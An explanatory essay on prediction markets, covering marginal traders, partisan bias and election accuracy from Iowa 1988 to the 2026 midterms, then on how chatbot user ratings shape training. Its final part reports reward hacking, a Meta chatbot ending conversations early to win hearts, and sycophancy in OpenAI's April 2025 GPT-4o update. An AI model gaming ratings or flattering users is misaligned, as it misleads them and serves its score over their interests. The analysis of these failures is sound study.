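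Trades by price-sensitive people made prices better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. Everyone else's trades made them worse, as random trades would. The pattern appeared again in markets on whether scientific experiments would replicate. The informed group changed from question to question, and the person who was price-sensitive in the most markets (64) was not in 42 others. This is stronger support for an influential minority than the Iowa data, though people who push back may improve a price just by undoing random trades, without knowing anything new. (A recent study of Polymarket also credits an informed minority, as one of its authors writes in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*.)

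A crowd can also be accurate without a minority of marginal traders. Blackwell and Pickford (2011), in *The wisdom of the few or the wisdom of the many?*, asked students to predict their class's average exam mark. There was no market and so no such traders, but the forecasts were about as accurate as those of the Iowa markets. Students with better grades didn't predict better, and those who did well on one task didn't tend to do well on the next. This is only indirect evidence about partisan markets, since students predicting a class average have no obvious party to support.

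### What a price averages

Two models show how far bets by unbiased people can correct a price. Both concern a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If that contract costs π, the opposite contract costs 1 − π.

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their expected profit. Each therefore stakes an entire budget on the event if they think its chance is above π, and against it if they think the chance is below π. Each pair of opposite contracts costs $1, of which π comes from the person backing the event. The money staked on the event must therefore be a fraction π of the total:

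price = share of money whose owners believe the chance is higher than the price

If everyone has the same budget, the price equals the share of people who think the event's probability is higher than the price. At a price of 0.70, someone who puts the chance at 0.71 counts as much as someone who puts it at 0.99. The price is therefore a poor guide to the average belief. Manski shows that, at a price of π, the average can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². That range is 0.25 to 0.75 at a price of 0.50, and 0.81 to 0.99 at a price of 0.90.

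Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, assume more cautious traders, with logarithmic utility. For such people each doubling of wealth is worth the same, so they never risk everything on an uncertain event. The number of contracts each of them buys is

wealth × (belief − price) ÷ [price × (1 − price)]

with a negative number meaning a bet against the event. Purchases and sales must balance, so wealth × (belief − price) has to add up to zero over all traders. That happens only when the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth.

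Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.5. Partisans who put it at 0.7 own 70% of the money, and partisans who put it at 0.3 own the other 30%. Unbiased traders then join, with as much money as all the partisans combined.

| Money in the market | Manski's price | Wolfers and Zitzewitz's price |
|---|---|---|
| Partisans only, split 70 to 30 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Partisans plus an equal sum of unbiased money | 0.50 | 0.54 |

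In Manski's model, unbiased traders correct the price completely. They would have needed only 40% as much money as the partisans, because they stake everything as soon as the price is above 0.5. In the logarithmic model, unbiased traders bet less as the error shrinks. At a price of 0.54, they risk only about 7% of their wealth, while the partisans who believe the probability is 0.7 risk about 35%. Bringing the price within a point of the truth would take seven times as much unbiased money as partisan money.

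The logarithmic model is probably closer to how people treat large sums. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other degrees of caution and found that prices usually stayed close to the average belief, though Manski's case was the most extreme. Just before the 2004 election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win. Under every set of assumptions they tried, the average belief that fits both figures is close to 55%. But people who deposit $20 for fun may well stake all of it, which makes Manski's rule more plausible for small accounts.

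Both models take beliefs as given, so a market can do worse if traders mistake hopeful bets for informed ones, as happened in Seybert and Bloomfield's experiments.

### What correction requires

Partisans need no correction when the two sides bet equal amounts. In the example, an even split of the money would have given a price of 0.50 in both models. But equal numbers of bettors can still produce an uneven split if one side is richer or keener to bet.

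When biases don't balance, the market needs unbiased traders with enough capital. Iowa's 22 marginal traders had about $1,230, or a quarter of all the money invested. If a quarter of the money in the example belonged to unbiased traders, the price would fall from 0.70 to about 0.53 under Manski's rule, but only from 0.58 to 0.56 in the logarithmic model. Judging by these models, which fit vote-share contracts only loosely, the 22 could have corrected a lopsided market only by betting aggressively. The even split in Iowa could have offset most of the bias without them. The economist Christoph Siemroth argues that large traders should be well informed because they gain more from learning about the outcome, and that their bigger bets also move the price further. The marginal traders' larger stakes fit this theory but don't confirm it.

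Those traders must also be free to bet their money. The 1988 market excluded everyone without a tie to the university, did not lend money, and held deposits until after the election. The Iowa markets of 1994 were open to the world but limited each account to $500, so a wealthy expert could put in no more than a wealthy partisan. Such limits matter little in a balanced crowd, but in a lopsided one they can keep the price wrong even when many people have noticed the error.

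Finally, the contract must pay according to an outcome that traders can't dispute. A Dukakis supporter who expected Bush to win had a reason to hold Bush stock because it would pay $1.33 in November whatever anyone thought of Bush. A market on whether Bush or Dukakis would make the better president could never pay out on the answer. Its traders could profit only by guessing what others would later pay for the contract, and if most of them were partisan, the best guess might be a price that reflected their partisanship.

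## What do the trading records of real election markets show?

The Iowa market of 1988 had 192 traders, too few to settle whether a minority of unbiased traders had kept the price accurate. Online exchanges have since attracted far more people and money, and some have given researchers a record of every trade. These records show who took which side, who changed sides, and whose money could have moved the price.

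### Most Intrade traders never changed sides

In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (2014), Rothschild and Sethi examined every trade in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, an online exchange that has since closed. Over two years, 6,300 accounts traded nearly 13 million contracts, each paying $10 if a particular candidate won. The table covers the 5,906 accounts that traded contracts on Barack Obama or Mitt Romney.

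| Type of trader | Share of accounts | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Always bet on the same side | 87% | 32% |
| Strongly favoured one side | 7% | 37% |
| Took either side | 6% | 15% |
| Arbitrageurs | 1% | 16% |

Arbitrageurs look for inconsistent prices. If they can sell an Obama contract and a Romney contract for a total of more than $10, they make a profit whoever wins. The busiest account on Intrade made about 70,000 trades and earned $61,871 without ever having more than $9,877 at risk.

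The 6% who took either side most resemble the unbiased marginal traders of the Iowa study, but they did too little of the trading to have been the only people who moved the price in response to news. Rothschild and Sethi suggest how one-sided traders could also have moved it. Suppose Obama's contract costs 60 cents per dollar of payout when a poll shows him gaining. Obama's backers think the poll is important and buy until the price reaches 64 cents, while Romney's backers think it means little and are happy to sell at that price. The price has then responded to the news even though nobody has changed sides.

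This is a proposal for future research, and the trading records don't test it. The records also don't include traders' party affiliations. A trader with no political loyalty who thought Obama's contract was too cheap throughout the campaign would leave the same record as a devoted Democrat.

### The trader who held up Romney's price

One account lost $6.9 million betting on Romney. Rothschild and Sethi say in their introduction that it placed more than a third of all bets on Romney to win. Later they put its share of the money at a third in the last two weeks and about a quarter over the whole campaign.

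On the afternoon of election day, Intrade had standing offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 or 71 cents. Rothschild and Sethi traced most of these orders to the same account. Obama's price could not rise above about 71 cents until other traders had bought everything on offer at that price. By 7:30 p.m. that would have cost more than $100,000, and nobody could transfer new money to the exchange at short notice.

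Meanwhile, Obama's price was rising on Betfair, a larger exchange. Intrade's price stayed flat until 9 p.m., when Colorado became the last swing state to close its polls. The trader then withdrew the orders, and Obama's price on Intrade jumped to Betfair's level. Holding the price down for the last 90 minutes had cost the trader more than $375,000.

The trader may have believed in Romney's chances, but could consistently have paid less for Romney contracts on Betfair, though Betfair was harder for Americans to use. Rothschild and Sethi doubt that the bets were insurance against stock-market losses, because share prices hardly responded to the race that year. They think the likeliest motive was to make Romney look more competitive to donors, volunteers and voters, though the records can't prove it.

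A trader like this, who often posted offers close to the current price, would probably have counted as marginal under the Iowa definition. Marginal traders influence the price, but they can be biased.

### When a skewed crowd skews the price

During the 2024 campaign, prediction markets gave Donald Trump a better chance than the leading poll-based models did. Critics said this was because the traders were mostly young men, who leaned toward Trump. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) tested this explanation with records from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange that began listing election contracts a month before the vote.

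They start with a model in which the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the money each trader commits. Each person has a type, such as a political leaning. If traders see the electorate as more like themselves than it is, the distortion of the price is approximately

selection gap × dependence of belief on type × sensitivity of the forecast

The selection gap is the difference between the traders' average type, weighted by money, and the voters' average type. The dependence is the fraction of a trader's difference from the average voter that the trader mistakenly attributes to the whole electorate. The sensitivity converts an error about the electorate into an error about a candidate's chance of winning.

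Suppose the average voter comes from an area that votes 50% Republican, while the average dollar in the market comes from one that votes 30% Republican. The selection gap is −20 points. If the dependence is one tenth, meaning that traders' estimates of the national Republican vote fall by 0.1 points for each point their area is less Republican, traders will on average think the country is two points less Republican than it is. If each point is worth five points of win probability, the Republican's contract will be 10 cents too cheap. If traders' beliefs don't depend on where they live, the selection gap won't distort the price, however large it is.

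In a simpler version of the model, people forecast only from their own type and stake equal amounts. The distortion then follows the covariance formula for a skewed survey, with beliefs in place of opinions.

### Who traded on Kalshi, and on which side

Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf anonymised records of $338 million in purchases between 4 October and election day. Men made up 86% of the traders, and just over half were under 30, compared with about 20% of adult citizens. The records did not include party, so they used the 2024 vote in each trader's home zip code instead. The average resident lived in a zip code that voted 49% Republican and the average trader in one that voted 45% Republican, but the average dollar of trading came from a zip code that voted 28% Republican. By location, the selection gap was about −22 points, which would have pushed prices toward Kamala Harris.

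Even so, 60% of the money went to Republican positions, which paid if a Republican won. That share largely follows from the price, although Crane and Strumpf treat it as evidence that traders did not follow their local politics. As in Manski's model, the money splits between the two sides in proportion to their prices, whoever the traders are, and Trump's price on Kalshi averaged about 57 cents in the last month.

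Comparisons between traders from different places are more informative. Crane and Strumpf count someone from a zip code that voted 80–20 for Trump as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat, and use these weights to calculate an average for each party. The last column of the table gives the difference between Republicans and Democrats in the share of money they put on Republican positions.

| Number of trades | Share of traders | Share of volume | Money on Republican positions | Party gap |
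|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.1% | 28% | 6.8 points |
| 2–10 | 57% | 1.9% | 53% | 6.9 points |
| 11–100 | 24% | 4.7% | 54% | 4.5 points |
| More than 100 | 5% | 93% | 64% | −0.2 points |

People who traded only once put 73% of their money in the presidential market on Harris and lost 56 cents per dollar. They may have been expressing support or may have liked the long odds, since Harris contracts cost about 40 cents for most of the period. Partisan loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because even one-time traders classified as Republicans put 68% of their money on Democratic positions.

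Mixed zip codes make the party gap look smaller than it is. When Crane and Strumpf compared only zip codes that had voted more than 75% for one party, the gap was 31 points for people with one trade and 37 points for those with two to ten. For people with more than 100 trades it was −2.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### How neutral were the heavy traders?

Crane and Strumpf call their results the first direct confirmation of the marginal-trader hypothesis in a major election market. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but three details weaken the claim.

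About four-fifths of the heavy traders' volume came from people who had at least a tenth of their money on each side of the presidential contracts. These people traded mostly on price movements, and their local politics made no difference to their positions. But the heavy traders who committed to one side had a party gap of 4.8 points, or 20 points in strongly partisan zip codes, so trading a lot doesn't by itself remove partisanship.

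The heavy traders' influence also depends on how one measures it. They account for 93% of volume, counting both purchases and sales, but active traders buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly. They supplied only about 63% of the money spent on party-linked contracts, and about 55% in the main presidential market. The model weights traders by the money they commit, so casual traders, whose bets did follow their local politics, may have had far more than 7% of the influence.

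The estimate of how closely heavy traders' positions follow their local politics is imprecise. Casual traders in a zip code that was 10 points more Republican put about 5 points more of their money on Republican positions. For heavy traders, the estimated difference was 0.8 points, with a margin of error from −0.3 to 2.4. With a selection gap of 22 points, even a weak link between politics and belief could noticeably distort the price.

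None of this supports the critics of 2024. Any distortion from the traders' location would have favoured Harris, so it can't explain why the market favoured Trump. The shortage of women can't explain it either, because among people who traded only once, women put 36% of their money on Republican positions and men put 25%, and among heavy traders there was no clear difference between the sexes.

Zip codes are a crude substitute for party, because a city's traders may not vote like their neighbours. Crane and Strumpf checked this with data from PredictIt, another exchange, which recorded many users' party registration. On PredictIt, the vote in a user's area closely tracked the user's registration. This supports using zip codes, though Kalshi's traders could be different.

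Kalshi supplied the data for the analysis and benefits from the conclusion. It doesn't publish records of individual users' trades, as Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis.

### Scoring the forecasts of 2024

For yes-or-no questions, researchers often use a simpler Brier score than the one from the Good Judgment Project's tournament:

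(forecast probability − result)²

where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, half of what it would score in the tournament's version, which adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes.

Crane and Strumpf averaged each forecaster's daily scores over the last month of the campaign, or for as long as Kalshi listed the contract.

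| Forecaster | President, national | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (market) | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 races) |
| Kalshi (market) | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt (market) | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

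In the national race, every market beat every model. But this was a single election, so the best score went to whichever forecast gave Trump the highest probability, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Someone who had said 80% every day without looking at any evidence would have scored 0.04. If Harris had won, Kalshi's average price of about 57% would have scored roughly 0.33 and the models about 0.25. The battleground states add little independent evidence, since Trump won all seven.

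The markets' advantage was much smaller in the Senate, where Kalshi barely beat FiveThirtyEight, and it disappeared in the House. FiveThirtyEight's model did better than Kalshi in 20 of the 24 House districts, and a trader who followed it would have earned 58 cents per dollar. Kalshi had opened these contracts only six days before the election, and they attracted just $236,000, compared with $168 million for the two main presidential contracts. Crane and Strumpf argue that skilled traders had little reason to correct the prices with so little money in the market. That is plausible, but they concede that six days are too few to tell whether light trading or chance explains Kalshi's poor result.

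A longer record is more useful for detecting partisan bias. Crane and Strumpf cite the economist Eric Zitzewitz, who studied market returns from 1880 to 2025 and found no evidence that the markets systematically overpriced candidates of the left or the right. His data don't identify the traders, so he can't explain why. Past traders were no more representative than Kalshi's. Of 80 people named in newspapers as betting on the 1900 election in New York, all were men and 44% were bankers or brokers. New York's betting markets nevertheless favoured the winner in all but one presidential election from 1884 to 1940.

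### PredictIt's limit of $850

If a neutral minority corrects prices by betting more than everyone else, a limit on bets should make that harder. PredictIt capped each trader's investment in a contract at $850. In the last month of the 2024 campaign, its price for Trump averaged 53%, above the models' 50% to 51% and below the other markets' 57% to 60%.

Crane and Strumpf also examined 962 people who had traded PredictIt's Trump–Clinton contract in 2016. Registered Republicans bought 58% of their contracts on Trump's side and registered Democrats 36%, a gap of 22 points. They describe this as several times the gap on Kalshi and attribute the difference to the cap. But the Kalshi figure they use includes politically mixed zip codes, which shrink the gap. In strongly partisan zip codes, Kalshi's casual traders had a wider gap than PredictIt's users. The PredictIt gap is also based on only 178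 Democrats and 61 Republicans, because the data gave no major-party registration for the rest.

PredictIt users didn't always bet on the candidate they wanted to win. People who had donated to Hillary Clinton's campaign bought more Trump contracts than otherwise similar users did. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as insurance, since the contracts would pay out if Trump won.

The 2024 prices fit the theory that caps prevent correction, but PredictIt also charged high fees and its members were politically engaged. One election can't separate these effects, and the uncapped markets would not have had the advantage that year if Trump had lost.

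### Polymarket's large bettor and its skilled few

Polymarket, an offshore exchange where people bet with cryptocurrency, gave Trump a higher probability than any other market that Crane and Strumpf examined. That probability averaged 59.5% over the final month, 2.4 points above Kalshi's. During that month, one trader with several accounts built up a bet on Trump that the *Wall Street Journal* put at more than $30 million. Sethi, who had studied the Romney trader, told the newspaper that manipulation had probably caused the high price. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became known. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much the bet raised the price.

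This trader won and the Romney trader lost, but a single result can't show whether either had better information than the market. The bet also matters for Kalshi because prices on the two exchanges moved together. Kalshi's records can't show where the price originated, so its two-sided traders may have been copying a price that people on Polymarket had set.

Polymarket's trades are public, so researchers can follow its accounts over time. Gómez-Cram and colleagues attributed price discovery, the process by which new information enters a price, to about 3% of 1.72 million accounts. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) reports that their study identified a small group of persistently skilled traders whose trades are associated with more accurate prices afterwards. This association would appear whether the traders knew something new or were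 only the first to react to public news.

The few skilled traders can't run a market by themselves, because they need other people to trade with. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that rational traders who share the same starting beliefs would not trade on private information. Buyers would take an offer to sell as a sign that the seller knew something bad, and refuse it. Informed traders can profit only if others bet for fun, out of loyalty, or because they interpret the news differently. Those people's losses pay the informed traders for their research. Removing the other 97% of accounts could therefore make the price less accurate, even if those accounts contribute no information.

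Heavy trading is also a poor sign of skill. On Kalshi, returns rose with the number of trades, but Polymarket data show a different pattern. Pew Research Center followed nearly 12,000 Polymarket accounts for six weeks in 2026. Of the roughly 11% that made at least 1,000 trades, 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% gained more than $1,000. The study covered trading on all subjects, and accounts that focused on politics were the least active, with a median of 13 trades.

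Some errors may persist despite the skilled minority. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar, as if people overpaid for long shots, but the margin of error includes zero. Counting every contract equally reduced the loss to 6 cents, and grouping related contracts into events turned it into a gain of 4 cents. Political long shots lost money both per dollar invested and per contract, so a price of 5 cents on an outsider may overstate their chance of winning.

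### The midterm elections of 2026

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 produced hundreds of results in one day. Democrats won both the House and the Senate, as the markets had predicted, and people had bet more than $1.48 billion on the day's races, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). One surprise came in conservative South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated the Republican Darline Graham.

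Markets had also missed earlier in the year. In August, a candidate in Wisconsin lost after Kalshi's price had implied a 95% chance of winning. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Kalshi's founders replied, "5% is not 0%." Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) also lists surprises in Brazil and Serbia. The founder's defence is sound for a single race, because one in twenty such favourites should lose. Testing whether they lose at that rate would require the results of every contract priced near 95 cents, including all the favourites that won without attracting attention.

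The *New York Times* compared the markets with poll-based forecasts. According to passages quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), the markets did no better than the forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better near election day, when polls and forecasts had become stale. The forecaster G. Elliott Morris, who has an obvious interest in the result, reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026) that the newspaper's analysis ranked his own model, FiftyPlusOne, first over the whole campaign.

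The 2026 congressional elections were less favourable to markets than the 2024 presidential race, though part of the difference is luck. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) collected the final odds. Democrats had a 98% chance of winning the House according to FiftyPlusOne, 96% according to Silver Bulletin and about 94% on both markets. For the Senate, the figures were 79%, 82% and about 76%. The two models scored better because they gave the winning side a higher chance, as the markets had in 2024.

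*Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) scored the probabilities that Polymarket and Silver Bulletin gave for 415 House races on the day before the election. Polymarket had the better Brier score, 0.0249 to Silver Bulletin's 0.0285, but the difference was only about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. In 289 of the districts, the two forecasts had almost identical scores.

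Good Judgment, the company that employs the "superforecasters", compared their probabilities for 16 Senate races with Polymarket's. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives scores of 0.086 for the forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better), assuming the Democrat wins an undecided race in Alaska. In Iowa, the forecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance, compared with 43% on Polymarket. Sixteen races are a small sample, and Good Judgment was evaluating its own forecasters.

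In August, 87% of the congressional markets held less than $10,000, and ten accounts made up 17% of Polymarket's volume on congressional races, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026). A few hundred dollars can move the price in a market that small, so findings about the presidential market may not apply to these markets. Thin markets don't always forecast badly, though. Polymarket was at least as accurate as Silver Bulletin across House races.

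### Why "98% correct" says little

After the midterms, Kalshi and Polymarket both announced that the market favourite had won in 98% of races. Most of those races were easy to predict. R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) notes that about 270 of the 435 House members won by more than 15 points, and only about 70 won by five points or less. The companies' counts included districts where the winning margin was more than 50 points.

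R Street also reports an analysis by the Reason Foundation, a think tank, which separated races with public polls from those without. Pollsters tend to study close races, so a poll is a rough sign that a race is competitive. Kalshi's favourites won 99% of the 344 races without polls and 89% of the 210 races with them. Someone who matched Kalshi in the unpolled races and tossed a coin in the polled ones would have been right about 80% of the time overall.

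Even the 89% doesn't show whether the prices were accurate. If the favourites in the polled races cost 89 cents on average, their win rate matched their prices. If they cost 97 cents, traders were much too confident. Counting winners also treats a favourite at 51 cents the same as one at 99 cents. The editors of the *Literary Digest* judged their polls by counting winners too when they overlooked the polls' Republican skew.

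## Who rates a chatbot's answers, and what do the ratings teach it?

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings under a chatbot's answers can't be checked against an eventual result, as the price of an election contract can. Companies still use these ratings to choose which version of a model to release, and sometimes to train the next one, so the few people who press the buttons can change the answers that everyone gets.

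### From a heart to a different answer

A company first trains a language model on a huge body of text and then on examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model answers practice prompts, the company scores the answers with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Users don't see these practice answers, so a company that wants to use ratings as a signal can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would have rated them.

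*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, on feedback from users. Users could press and hold an answer to give it a heart.

1. Meta logged the chatbot's answers and labelled each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't.
2. Only about 0.1% of answers received hearts, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had them.
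3. They trained a reward model on this set to estimate the chance that an answer would get a heart.
4. They trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on that estimate. All three also had reward models for helpfulness and safety, which came from the judgments of expert annotators. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best.

The label of 0 covers readers who disliked an answer, readers who had no strong opinion, and readers who liked it but never press buttons. The reward model therefore learns what makes people react as well as what they like. Suppose a plain answer satisfies 90% of readers and a gushing one satisfies 50%, but only 0.1% of satisfied readers leave a heart for the plain answer, compared with 0.2% for the gushing one. The plain answer then gets hearts from 0.09% of all its readers and the gushing one from 0.10%, so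 training would favour the answer that fewer people liked.

Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

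The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million answers. The goodbyes arose because the people who gave hearts often did so to close a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The aggressive version learned to end conversations before users had finished, and in one example it repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Engineers call this reward hacking, because the model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

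Han and colleagues also found that their reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It was very good at its actual task, though. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users.

### Who presses the button

The published figures on how often people rate come from very different services.

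| Service | Answers rated | Conversations with a rating |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, a Meta research chatbot (2022) | 4.8% | 19% |
| Google's internal coding assistant (2025) | 0.6% | 2% |
| Meta AI (2025; hearts only) | 0.1% | – |

The first row comes from *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), which covers people who agreed to share their conversations. Of these users, 31% rated at least one message. Their ratings were informative, since paid reviewers judged the liked messages good more often than other messages, and the disliked ones much less often.

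The second row comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a nine-week study of 372 developers at Google, all of them regular users. The developers rated about 200 answers in about 120 conversations. At most about 120 people gave ratings, so at least about two-thirds of the developers rated nothing. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work.

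People also reveal their opinions in their follow-up messages, but these opinions are more often negative than positive. In the Google data, about 7% of the developers' messages were negative and 1% positive. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer and 17% were negative, including some complaints about correct refusals. A company that learned only from follow-up messages would hear mostly complaints, which hearts don't capture at all. On BlenderBot, which had buttons for both praise and complaints, 2.6% of messages got a thumbs-up and 2.2% a thumbs-down.

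The people in released chat logs are also self-selected. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), people in WildChat got free access to a model in return for sharing their conversations, and used it for everyday tasks. Another large collection comes from a site where people compare models side by side, and its conversations are shorter, with more odd or poorly defined requests. Both groups may behave differently from the customers of a commercial chatbot.

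Much less is known about the raters. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, though the association was weak. Of 78 respondents who had never given feedback through the interface, about a third hadn't known they could. But Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited through AI forums, their own social media and a paid survey panel, so the survey can't show what raters in general are like. They note that there is no freely available data on how many ChatGPT users submit feedback or what those users are like.

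Far better figures exist for users as a whole than for raters. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations. They found that men had outnumbered women among early users, but the gap had shrunk dramatically by July 2025. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Without the same figures for raters, outsiders can't calculate how much raters differ from users.

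The mix of raters can also change without anyone noticing. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Over that year, a growing share involved vulnerable users or risked distorting users' beliefs or decisions. This may be because better models make fewer plain mistakes, so fewer people rate conversations to complain about them. If 900 of 1,000 ratings concern mistakes and 100 concern personal conversations, halving the mistakes raises the personal share from 10% to 18%, even though the number of personal conversations stays the same. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish this effect from a real change in users or in the model.

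### How 2% of users can supply 38% of the ratings

Counting ratings gives extra influence to people who rate often. If a fraction p of users rate k times as often as everyone else, their share of all ratings is

p × k ÷ (p × k + 1 − p)

If 2% of users (p) each give 30 times as many ratings as other users (k), they supply 0.6 ÷ 1.58, or 38%, of all ratings. Suppose 90% of these frequent raters prefer a warm, flattering style, compared with 50% of other users. Then 51% of all users prefer that style, but 65% of the ratings favour it. This is the earlier covariance formula, with R as the number of times each person rates. The figures are invented because companies don't publish how ratings are distributed among their users.

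Frequent raters don't always distort the result. If they rate 30 times as often as others because they read 30 times as many answers, the ratings correctly represent the average answer, though they misrepresent the average person. A company should count each answer once if it wants to know how many of its answers people like, and each customer once if it wants to know how many of its customers are happy. The two aims conflict most when heavy users want something that others don't, such as companionship.

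### The wrong people or the wrong moment

Flattery could win too many thumbs-up for two reasons. People who rate answers may enjoy it more than people who don't rate, or nearly everyone may enjoy it at the time and be worse off later. Getting every user to rate would fix only the first problem. Suppose a chatbot praises the business plans of 1,000 people, all of whom rate the answer, and 800 press thumbs-up. A year later, only 300 are glad they took the advice. The 80% approval accurately reflects how the users felt when they read the answer, but it is weak evidence that the answer was good for them.

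Sharma and colleagues found evidence that fits the second fault. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments, or act in ways that didn't reflect their values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when a conversation showed that the user had acted on such advice, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. But it was above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

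So ratings seem to reflect the consequences only when users know about them before they rate. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers often recognised harm by the user's regret. The first fault could also contribute, since people who want an AI to make their decisions may be generous raters, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question.

A reward model trained on a mixture of signals doesn't necessarily favour the answers raters prefer. Sharma and colleagues had a Claude model answer 360 artificial prompts that invited this kind of harmful deference, 32 times each. They then picked the answers that scored highest on a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This didn't change the share of problematic answers much, so the reward model didn't discourage the behaviour, but it also didn't encourage it as strongly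 as raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

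OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second, on 2 May, said that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

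OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but such changes can still do harm together. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings signal has 0.3 times the weight of the main signal, the candid answer scores higher in total, by 0.92 to 0.87. Now suppose memory of past chats makes flattery more personal and adds 0.06 to the flattering answer's score. The flattering answer then scores higher, by 0.93 to 0.92. Without the ratings signal, it would have scored only 0.66, against 0.8 for the candid answer.

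Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly complain of sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices between pairs of answers and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision.

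This episode is good evidence that user ratings can help make a model worse, but not that they were the main cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its findings an early assessment and didn't publish the size of each effect. The trial suggests that unrepresentative raters were not the whole problem. If OpenAI assigned users to the trial at random, as companies normally do, they didn't choose to join, and OpenAI recorded their usage whether or not they rated anything. The favourable result therefore points at least partly to the second fault, which is that people like an answer at the time, whoever they are.

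The testers resemble the small, selected crowds that outperform large ones in forecasting, but a single success doesn't show that their instincts are reliable. To judge that, one would need to know how often they had objected to updates that turned out fine.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

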